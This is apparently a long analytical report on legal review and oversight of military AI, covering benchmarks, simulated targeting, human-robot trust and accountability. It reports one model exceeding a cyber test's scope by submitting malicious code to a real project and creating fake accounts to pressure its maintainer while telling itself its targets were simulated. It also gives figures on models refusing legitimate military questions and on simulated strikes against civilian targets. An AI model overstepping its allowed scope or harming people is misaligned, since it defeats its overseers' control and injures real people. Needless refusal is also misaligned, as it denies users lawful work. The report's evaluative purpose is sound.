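Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) add in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem* that it is hard to specify a goal so that a capable system pursues what its designers meant. They warn that apparently simple solutions may not work. Alcaraz's taxi waited until evening so that it could speed lawfully, and it would have passed any test that only counted broken rules.

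### Whether models refuse unlawful requests

The simplest way to test the planning assistant is to ask it for help with something illegal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) did this in *From Rogue to Safe AI* with eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. They wrote 322 requests that openly violated the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary IHL, including one for ways to disguise combatants as civilians and another for the tactics that would best terrorise a population into submission.

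The models refused between 88.8% and 100% of the requests, but they were much less consistent about giving reasons. The share of requests refused with an explanation ranged from 7.8% to 80.1%. A standard instruction listing acts prohibited by IHL and human rights law raised this range to between 32.3% and 98.5%. Explanations matter to a planning team because an officer who receives a refusal without one can't tell whether the problem is the target, the weapon or the wording.

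These were easy cases, because each request was a single message with an obviously unlawful purpose. Even so, Mavi and colleagues found that technical language and requests for computer code exposed weaknesses. The refusal rate also covers only unlawful requests, so a model that refused every question about war would score 100%.

Some language models refuse legitimate military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on such questions, written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Outright refusal rates reached 98.2%, and models evaded up to 21.3% of the questions without refusing outright. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military law and doctrine and found that ordinary military terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals. Two models refused questions about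 the orders that control when weapons may fire, even though the questions supplied the rules of engagement. Another model refused questions about the law of neutrality.

Refusals of this kind can make it harder to act lawfully. An officer might ask how to tell medical staff from fighters in order to protect the medical staff, and a model that refuses questions because of the words they contain would not answer.

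A model may also refuse even when its answer acknowledges a good reason to help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or subject to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the 14,650 requests. In 57.5% of cases, their answers engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve compliance, but the models typically still declined. The rules were not military, but the result matters for a legal layer because a system has to apply exceptions as well as prohibitions.

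### Choosing targets in simulated crises

A planning assistant mostly recommends actions, and it can recommend an unlawful one even when the request sounds lawful. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, therefore observed which targets three models chose in 90 simulated crises, 30 per model. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results are better evidence about how to test systems than about how current ones behave.

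In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and air strikes. Five strike options had military targets, five had targets with both military and civilian uses, such as a railway station, and five had civilian targets, such as a hospital.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation |
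|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

In the first column, the difference between Llama 3.1 and each of the other models was statistically significant, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 was not. Strikes on civilian targets varied little whether the crisis was set in eastern Europe, the Middle East or the South China Sea. An army's choice among these models would therefore have affected its legal risk.

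Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm the models tolerated. He gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value, which was the average from three attacks in the previous ten years. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average value of the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one answer would not have shown this increase.

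The scale is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't predict casualties. It ignores the time of day, warnings and the number of people nearby, and it gives military targets no value. A model could bomb a weapons factory in a crowded city without adding to its harm score, so the scale leaves out some of the incidental harm that proportionality is meant to limit. Strikes on dual-use targets, which all three models chose often, may be lawful or unlawful depending on facts that the simulation didn't include.

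Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged violence, because half the options were strikes. He also had no human players to compare with the models. But nothing forced a model to choose the hospital, and five military targets were always available. The results therefore show that these models sometimes chose clearly civilian targets without anyone telling them to.

### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) is a larger benchmark, or standard set of tests, with 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. It removes the names of countries, places and weapons, and adds legal dilemmas based on ICRC precedents, such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Each model had to recommend a course of action, and its *compliance score* was the share of legal constraints it respected when it answered.

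| Model | Compliance | Compliance with explicit reasoning | Compliance after 4-bit compression | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | – | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | – | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | – | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | – | – | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | – | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | – | – | 5.1% |
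| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | – | 12.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | – | 7.5% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%, restricted weapons 11% and other kinds 5%. The large commercial models tended to make subtle errors, such as misjudging proportionality when several objectives competed. The small models often approved direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Models that identified more of the relevant constraints also complied with more of them, so Li and colleagues think most violations occurred because the model failed to identify a legal problem.

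That would explain why compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Writing it out made them more likely to check whether a site was protected or whether the harm was proportionate. This method is easy to use, but even with it the best model still broke 5.5% of the constraints.

Compression had a much larger effect. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each of its internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which lets it run on a laptop or a drone. For Llama 3.2 3B, this cut compliance by about three quarters, from 31.0% to 7.5%, while its score for tactical quality fell by about two fifths. The small models were too poor at tactics to field even before compression, but the result shows why a reviewer should test the exact version that will go into service, since compressing a model is probably a material change.

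Li and colleagues also conclude that refusal rates are "completely decoupled" from lawful conduct. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less with the law when it did answer. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused one from the former Soviet region, although the violence and the legal dilemmas were comparable. This suggests that the refusals depended more on political sensitivity than on law.

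However, refusal and compliance have a correlation of about 0.69 across the nine models in the table, mainly because the small models did little of either. The refusal rate can help distinguish a large model with safety training from a small one that lacks it, but it is a poor way to choose between two good models.

### Who decided the right answers

Three experts in military law wrote checklists for WARBENCH, and three AI models used them to grade the answers. These three models were also among those tested. Li and colleagues compared possible graders with human experts on 27 scenarios. The three used in WARBENCH agreed with the experts in 85% to 93% of cases when they had the checklists, and in 67% to 78% when they did not.

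The checklists helped, but the graders' remaining error rate is about as large as the best model's 8% violation rate. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, graded 25 of the 27 scenarios correctly, and both of its mistakes were to pass unlawful decisions. A majority vote among three graders should remove some errors, but not those that the graders share. The gap between 92% and 31% is far too wide for grading errors to explain, but they might explain the gap between 92% and 88.5%.

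In their checklists, the experts also settled questions that the law leaves open. They turned proportionality into a comparison of expected advantage and harm, based on earlier cases. Reasonable commanders can disagree about such comparisons, so another panel of lawyers might have accepted some of the decisions counted as disproportionate force, the most common violation. An army could report disputed cases separately from clear ones, such as an attack on a working hospital with no military use.

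The scenarios also differ from operations because they describe the situation in writing, whereas a deployed system may have to work it out from sensors and unreliable reports. When Li and colleagues removed 60% of the sentences, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.52. Contradictory reports did more damage, cutting the score to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the information. Models often picked one version of events and ignored the conflict instead of asking for clarification or becoming more cautious. These scores measure tactics, so they don't show how far legal compliance would have fallen.

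### What a 92% score means over many decisions

A planning assistant would make many recommendations in a campaign. Assume that it has a 92% chance of complying each time, and that each result is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* recommendations without a violation is then:

$$P(\text{no violation}) = 0.92^n$$

The chance of no violations is 43% over 10 recommendations and about 1.5% over 50. Over 1,000, the army should expect 80 violations. To have a 95% chance of none in 1,000, the assistant would have to comply about 99.995% of the time.

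A benchmark of this size can't establish anything close to that. Even a perfect record on 136 independent scenarios would show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate was below about 2.2%. That limit would apply to real use only if the scenarios were representative of it, and WARBENCH's are not, because Li and colleagues built legal dilemmas into them. Ordinary decisions may be easier, so the 92% is not an estimate of performance in the field.

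Independence is the weakest assumption. It can fail if strikes on civilian targets cluster in some simulations, as they did in Drinkall's results. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, out of at most 252 actions. If the strikes had been independent, about 97% of its simulations would have contained at least one, but only 66.7% did. For Gemini 2.5, the expected figure was 59% and the actual figure was 16.7%. Most of its simulations had no such strikes, and those that had any averaged more than five.

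The simple calculation can therefore overestimate the chance that something goes wrong and underestimate the harm when it does. This matters more for software than for soldiers, because a force may run many copies of the same model. If an unfamiliar type of building leads one copy to misclassify a hospital, the others will probably make the same mistake.

### Correct answers and harmful actions

A security test in July 2026 gave a reason to doubt an assumption behind many tests of legal knowledge, that a system will avoid an act if it can identify what is wrong with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious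 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

In October, the institute's researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies.

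Although the incident concerned computer security rather than the law of war, it is a serious problem for any legal review that relies on questions and answers. The planning assistant might correctly explain why a hospital is protected and then, while pursuing a mission, recommend a strike on one. A reviewer needs to observe what the assistant does when breaking a rule would help it complete its task.

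Mythos 5 also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat a violation as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nobody was real. A system that can convince itself that its targets are simulated would be dangerous in a war.

### A checklist for the reviewer

Before approving the planning assistant, or another system with a legal layer, a reviewer could work through these points:

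1. List the intended uses, and the law that applies to each, with a date. Include uses that affect targeting even if a person makes the final decision.
2. Record the exact version under test, including its compression, instructions, sensors and connections to other systems. Test that version.
3. Find out who wrote the correct answers. Have a second group of lawyers answer a sample independently, and separate disputed cases from clear violations.
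4. Check the graders against people on enough cases to measure their errors, and don't let a model grade itself.
5. Include lawful requests and justified exceptions. Report wrongful refusals alongside unlawful actions.
6. Give the system a mission that would be easier to complete by breaking a rule, and judge its actions as well as its explanations.
7. Run long scenarios, and count both the runs with a violation and the violations in each of those runs.
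8. Remove some of the information and contradict the rest. See whether the system stops or asks for help.
9. Report results for each rule and type of situation, with the number of trials and the highest violation rate that the results can't rule out.
10. Turn every gap between the tests and the intended use into a condition, such as a speed limit or a ban on use in cities. If no workable condition closes a serious gap, refuse approval.
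11. Decide in advance what will trigger another review: a software update, a new use, an unfamiliar environment or a change in the law. Keep some test scenarios secret from the supplier, so that nobody can train the next version to pass them.

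## Checking conduct during a mission and handing decisions back to people

A search rover that has passed its legal review can still meet a situation nobody tested, or develop a fault while searching a building. Its teammates then have to notice the problem, often from another room and with only a few messages to go on. Hunt and colleagues propose that every team member, human or robot, keep updating estimates of the others. They call these estimates trust.

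### Capability, predictability and integrity

Hunt and colleagues took the model's three elements from Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh and arranged them so that each builds on the one before.

*Capability* is whether a teammate can do a particular task. An observer judges it from what the teammate is doing and which goal the task serves. *Predictability* is the likelihood that the teammate will succeed in a given context, so the observer also considers where and when it is acting. *Integrity* is how far the action supports the team and complies with its set principles, so the observer also considers why the teammate is acting.

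Observers judge a robot's integrity by its goal priorities and the codified principles, and they also consider values when judging a person's integrity. The legal layer therefore affects their judgement mainly through integrity, which also includes loyalty to the team.

In this model, integrity is a property of each action, not of the robot. If the rover leaves to save its battery when nobody needs it, teammates might judge that neutrally, but they would judge it badly if a colleague was waiting for help. The record of these judgements becomes the robot's reputation. Judging actions suits a legal check in one respect, because legal judgements also concern particular acts, and nobody has to guess the machine's internal state.

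The way the elements build on one another is less suited to checking conduct during a mission. A rover with a broken radio looks less capable, which makes it harder to predict, and this lowers the estimate of its integrity even if it has broken no rule.

### The belief network

Each team member would store its estimates in a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of linked nodes. A node might represent a task, a goal or a teammate's reputation. It has possible states, such as "achieved" and "not achieved", with a probability for each. After every relevant event, the member updates the probabilities:

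$$P(R_i) = P(R_{i-1}) + f(w_c)$$

Here $P(R_{i-1})$ is the probability of a state before event *i*, $P(R_i)$ is the probability afterwards, and $f(w_c)$ is an amount that experts set for the context *c*. In the paper's example, a goal has two tasks weighted 9 to 1. Completing the first task adds 90 percentage points to the probability of "achieved", which rises from 0% to 90%, while "not achieved" falls to 10%.

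That 90% is closer to a measure of progress than to a probability. If the first task is finding a bomb and the second is making it safe, a team that can't do the second has no chance of reaching its goal. Hunt and colleagues note that a task's contribution depends on how critical it is, but adding up contributions would be a poor way to represent law. If a designer gave "search the flat" a weight of 9 and "get consent" a weight of 1, a rover that searched without consent would score 90%. A legal requirement needs its own node, where success on other tasks can't offset a failure.

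The paper's second equation is for predicting one state from another, such as a robot's capability from its reputation. It contains an error:

$$P(A) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(A \mid B)}$$

The right-hand side equals *P*(*B*), not *P*(*A*). Suppose that over 100 missions a robot succeeded in 50 (*A*), had a good reputation in 60 (*B*), and both were true in 45. Then *P*(*A* ∩ *B*) is 0.45 and *P*(*A* | *B*) is 45/60, or 0.75. Dividing 0.45 by 0.75 gives 0.6, the share of missions with a good reputation. Dividing 0.45 by *P*(*B* | *A*), which is 0.9, would correctly give *P*(*A*) as 0.5. For the purpose the paper describes, *P*(*A* | *B*) is itself the useful number, because it is the success rate of a robot with a good reputation, here 75%.

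Webb and Hunt later outlined a system in which each robot has two networks, one for its trust in its teammates and one for its estimate of their trust in it. If a teammate violated a regulation, the robot's trust in that teammate would fall, and it might monitor them more closely. If people began to override the robot or delegate less to it, its estimate of their trust would fall, and it might explain itself. Webb and Hunt say that many of the measurements still need stronger evidence.

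### Three minutes without an answer

*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of part of the model, which the project team ran in December 2023 in a former department store in Bristol. The team recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. Each of the 22 participants searched about 200 square metres for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled rovers. They scanned codes with a tablet, and at half of the ten locations they had to call a rover over to help. The rovers seemed autonomous, but two experimenters were driving them, and no participant voiced any suspicion of this.

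For half the participants, communications failed from the third minute to the sixth. Anyone who called a rover during that time received the message "Robot is unavailable", while the rovers continued along their planned routes.

Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire before and after the search. Afterwards, trust was significantly lower in the group that had lost contact than in the group that had not. Participants also rated whether the robots had integrity and acted as part of the team, and the change in both ratings was significantly worse in the group that had lost contact. This group also sent about 35 messages per person, compared with 12, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds on average, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds.

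The rovers had broken no rule, and they missed calls only because the experiment included an outage. Some participants still called them rude, and one thought they were "doing something selfish". Another first assumed there was a signal problem, but began to wonder about integrity after three or four failed calls. The rating fell because of a communication fault, much as the model's structure would lead one to expect. It can't be read as a measure of legal compliance, since a rover that answered every call promptly while filming people's bedrooms might have scored very well.

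Milivojevic and colleagues also proposed the number of tasks that the person and robot completed together as a behavioural sign of integrity. That number did not differ significantly between the groups, so the two measures of integrity gave different results. With only 11 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Did the project ever test the legal layer?

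The University of Bristol said the project aimed for trustworthy behaviour "within legal, ethical, and operational constraints", but none of the project's published experiments seems to have tested the legal constraints. Baber and colleagues included legal limits in their definition of integrity in the earlier "ladder of trust" paper. Their simulation, however, put four software agents in a maze where the only conflict was between selfish goals, such as collecting tokens, and team goals, such as freeing a trapped teammate.

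A later experiment, *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), came closer to a hard choice. In it, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help for 30 seconds because it was getting somebody else out of the building, but the player couldn't see the rescue. Half the players were told only that the robot was busy, while the others were told about the evacuation.

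Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game. It fell from about 8 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end, it had recovered to 7.9 among those who received the explanation and 6.2 among the others. On a longer questionnaire, the two groups' scores dropped by nearly the same amount (5.8 and 6.4 points), so the ratings during the game are better evidence that explaining helped.

The robot did the same thing in both versions, but its integrity rating rose among players who had been told the reason and fell among those who hadn't. No law applied to the robot's choice, and the project ended without a published trial in which one did.

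### An explanation can be wrong

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, ran a larger experiment in which a robot departed from its orders. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) put 82 people, mostly students, through a virtual military mission. Each participant followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. The researchers had told participants to stick strictly to the planned route because it had been agreed with the pilot. The robot followed the route in a training run, but during the mission itself it suddenly turned off towards a riverbed.

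The robot told half the participants that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, and gave the rest no reason. Trust on a seven-point scale stayed stable in the first group and fell in the second, leaving a gap of 1.2 points that was still 0.8 at the end. The explanation did not increase participants' workload or make them worse at their own task of counting possible bombs. The robot spoke only in the group that received explanations, so its voice may account for some of the effect.

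The mission's outcome also varied between participants. Some arrived two minutes early, while others learned that the mission had failed because the riverbed had not fully dried and quicksand blocked the way. At the end, trust differed by 1.6 points between success and failure, which was larger than the effect of explaining. Ratings of the robot's integrity also varied with the outcome, although the robot had made the same decision for the same reason in both cases.

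The most worrying detail for a legal layer is that the explanation was partly false in the missions that failed. Participants could not know this, and until they read about the quicksand on the screen, they trusted the robot about as much as those whose riverbed really was dry. A plausible reason protected trust whether or not it was correct. If a rover reports that it entered a flat because it was empty, its team may be satisfied, but somebody still has to check whether the flat was empty.

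Recording legal compliance separately from the trust score would be safer. For each legal requirement, the rover could report compliance, a breach or an undetermined result, along with the sensor readings used. Trust would still matter when assigning tasks. A drop in trust would prompt a check of the legal record but would not prove a breach, and high trust would not excuse one.

### Agreeing in advance when to hand over

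Watching a robot is useful only if people can change what it does. *Variable autonomy* means control can move between the robot and its human teammates during a mission. Webb and Hunt describe levels ranging from full autonomy, through supervised autonomy, to a person driving the robot remotely.

They want the team to write down before the mission who will do what at each level of autonomy, and what will change that level. Armed forces call this document a *concept of operations*. A person may take control, or the robot may hand it back when it reaches an agreed trigger. For example, an unreliable drone flying near civilians would have to drop to a lower level of autonomy. The document also sets out when a robot must signal uncertainty. Investigators can later use it as a standard for working out whether the machine, a person or the plan was at fault.

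Handing a decision back to a person reduces how much trust in the robot the situation requires, because the robot no longer makes the decision. It does not make anyone trust the robot more. Webb and Hunt think some choices need more trust than a robot could ever earn. One is the choice in their example, where a robot must either keep watching a building or help a civilian to leave.

They give no numerical thresholds, so a team would have to supply its own. For the search rover, the triggers might look like this:

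| Trigger | What the rover does while waiting | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilian needs help while the rover is watching a building | Sends pictures and keeps both in view if it can | Mission commander | Guides the civilian out |
| A flat may be occupied and nobody has consented to a search | Stops at the door | Operator | Stays outside |
| Somebody is inside the danger distance and the bomb has a running timer | Keeps the disruptor locked and reports the distance and time left | Named bomb-disposal officer | Keeps the disruptor locked |
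| Sensors disagree about whether a room is empty | Stops and reports the disagreement | Operator | Treats the room as occupied |

The last column is the hardest to fill in because whoever writes the default is making a value judgement that the handover was meant to leave to somebody at the scene. For example, if a rover keeps watching the building while it waits for an answer, surveillance takes priority over the civilian for those minutes.

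The robot must also recognise that it has reached a trigger. If its software misclassifies a trapped civilian as a bystander, it won't request a human decision. People therefore need to be able to step in without a request, with enough information to see the problem themselves.

### Lost contact and too little time

A handover fails if the request can't get through. In the Bristol experiment, the rovers could safely continue on their routes because nothing depended on them. A rover on a real mission would need a rule for each situation, such as stopping at a door or returning to the last place it had a signal. Its authority should end at limits set beforehand, as with the search drone in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture.

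People also need instructions for an outage. When the Bristol rovers stopped responding, some participants stood still and kept pressing the button, while others carried on alone and came back later. The most common first reaction was to call the other robot, which didn't help because both had lost contact.

Even with a good connection, the operator may not have enough time to respond. Suppose the minehunting boat has 90 seconds left to turn away from a ship. Its request takes 5 seconds to arrive, the operator needs 60 seconds to understand the situation and decide, and the order takes 5 seconds to return. That leaves 20 seconds to spare. If the operator first has to spend 30 seconds finishing with another boat, the order arrives too late. To allow for such delays, the boat would have to send its request earlier, when the evidence of a problem is weaker, so the operator would receive more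 requests that turn out to be unnecessary.

Targeting software can leave people even less time for each decision. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that the Maven Smart System, which the United States uses and NATO has bought, could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, twenty people sharing the decisions equally would each have 72 seconds per decision. A fighter pilot supervising drones may have less time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a pilot who, in the rush, might not notice that a list of targets mistakenly includes a civilian airliner.

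### Do people approve without judging?

Many critics expect the person in charge to approve the machine's decisions without properly checking them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions". The psychological mechanism is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it should be followed.

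Experimental evidence supports the worry. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, then had a robot disagree with them at random. Participants reversed their identifications in response.

More recent studies are less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than the public did and, according to Defense One (2026), were less than half as likely to follow it when it was wrong.

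Training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and answering a survey for a little course credit is very different from choosing targets under fire. The cadets also still made some errors.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes an experiment conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause extensive incidental harm. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

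In a field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, military participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people are unlikely to describe their own decisions as blind, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence about what they would do.

These results count against the claim that people always defer to machines, but they don't show that people check properly. Someone who trusts a human analyst more than a computer may still check neither recommendation carefully, and none of these studies had participants make hundreds of decisions over a long shift. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a legal layer could therefore make its supervisors less attentive to the mistakes that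 remain.

Trusting a system too little can also be fatal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Telling the crew to be sceptical of the system would not have helped.

A careful supervisor can also fail because the software removes options before the supervisor sees them. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the system's choice. If the software has already discarded a better alternative, studying the remaining targets will not reveal it. The rover team has the same problem if the rover reports only the routes it classifies as lawful and has wrongly excluded one.

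Shereshevsky worries more about the volume of targets than about officers deferring to the system. A traditional process might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone partly because they could not strike everything. Even if officers checked all fifty conscientiously and approved only lawful strikes, they could still cause far more destruction than before. A handover that covers only whether a strike is lawful leaves out the officer's freedom to decide against it.

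A high approval rate is weak evidence that an officer is reviewing an autonomous system's recommendations properly. An officer who approves 990 of 1,000 recommended strikes may have a very good system or may have stopped reading. To test this, an armed force could mix in 20 strikes that it knows to be unlawful and block them from being carried out. If the officer approves 15 of those, the force has little assurance that anyone judged the other strikes.

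## Keeping people accountable for what the system does

An officer can stop reading a machine's recommendations and still sign off on every strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing in September at which witnesses warned of this problem, saying that AI can shape the decisions that lead to a strike while one person remains formally responsible for the final decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

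If one of those strikes kills civilians, investigators can learn from the signature whom to question first, but not whether that officer could have prevented the deaths or who else should answer for them.

### Why accountability can't be a limit on actions

A legal layer checks a system's actions, but accountability depends on the people and institutions around the machine. If two rovers search identical flats in the same way, a check of the search alone must give both the same result. This holds even if one team's commander reports to an independent inspector and the other team has no commander, so that nobody will answer for its search.

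A designer can make the rover wait for a named officer's approval, and the Autonomy Under Law Architecture similarly links each system to an identified legal person. These measures put a name on record, but they don't ensure that the officer understood the plan or that anyone would discipline them for approving a bad one.

People can be held accountable even if the system has no legal layer. A court martial could punish the officers who deployed it, but only after it had done harm.

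### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that better institutions can't solve the problem, because nobody could fairly be responsible for some of the things autonomous machines do. Andreas Matthias named this the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. His argument has three steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.
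2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can't always predict or control its behaviour.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) quotes Matthias's warning about the "injustice of holding men responsible" for machines they can't sufficiently control.

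Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and added a moral premise about war:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The designers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible if they warned the buyer that it might choose the wrong targets.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the orders don't determine which targets the weapon chooses.
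4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so using the weapon is unjust.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but are not mature enough to take the blame themselves.

Matthias's second premise depends on the system learning while in use, which an armed force can prevent by freezing the software before its legal review. That weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a frozen neural network can still behave unexpectedly when a scene differs from its training data. His first premise, that responsibility requires control, is more disputable. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite that nobody could have predicted, since the owner chose to keep the dog. It is much easier to justify making people pay for damage they couldn't control than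 imprisoning them for it, so the argument's strength depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

### A strike on the wrong convoy

Walker-Munro and Assaad describe a pilot who attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed its vehicles as military targets. An investigation finds that the convoy was carrying refugees and that the drones had misinterpreted their sensor data.

A stricter version of the case is a harder test of the replies to Matthias and Sparrow. In it, the drones carry the weapons and choose the targets. Their software has passed its legal review, and a colonel authorises them to attack towed artillery on one road for two hours, within the reviewer's conditions. The refugees are farmers, whose tractors are pulling trailers loaded with irrigation pipes under tarpaulins. The software classifies the trailers as guns, an error that no test had revealed, and the drones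 kill eleven people.

### Do commanders remain responsible?

Militaries usually reply that commanders answer for whatever they deploy. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes taking that responsibility as a US Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised his men to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

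Ramos didn't know the relevant facts, so by Matthias's first premise he was not responsible. Yet it seems right that he had to report and explain what had happened. The colonel can do the same, and superiors can decide whether the colonel should stay in command. The reply therefore succeeds for the duty to answer.

It doesn't work for criminal liability in the convoy case. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the colonel believed the targets were guns. Some courts have accepted a lower standard. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003, it held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. But recklessness means knowingly taking a risk, and nobody knew that the software confused pipes with guns.

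Lawyers also use *command responsibility* in a narrower sense than soldiers do. It makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A drone can't commit a crime, and none of the colonel's soldiers did, so the doctrine doesn't apply. Walker-Munro and Assaad quote a proposal to judge the person behind the machine directly, as if the machine were only an instrument, but that person would still need intent or knowledge to be liable.

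Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives an example in which even the scope of the commander's decision is unclear. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it searches the area for them one by one. If its attacks then violate the law of armed conflict, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target bears command responsibility. A clear rule on when an approval expires would help, but command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate, which would still be missing.

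Once investigators have reported that the software mistakes farm trailers for artillery, a colonel who sends the same drones to another farming district knows the risk. Ignoring it could be reckless, or at least a breach of military discipline. British service law, for instance, makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. Commanders who receive an incident report can therefore be responsible for repeating an error that was nobody's fault the first time.

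### Are states responsible for their forces?

State responsibility doesn't usually depend on anyone's state of mind. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. A government whose officers launched the drones can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

The state is responsible, however, only if it violated a legal obligation. If the reviewer, the colonel and everyone else took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would conclude that the strike was tragic but lawful. Others would treat an attack on civilians as a breach even if the mistake was reasonable. On the first view, the state owes the farmers' families nothing under IHL. Even on the second, few international courts could hear a claim from the families, who would generally depend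 on their own government to pursue it.

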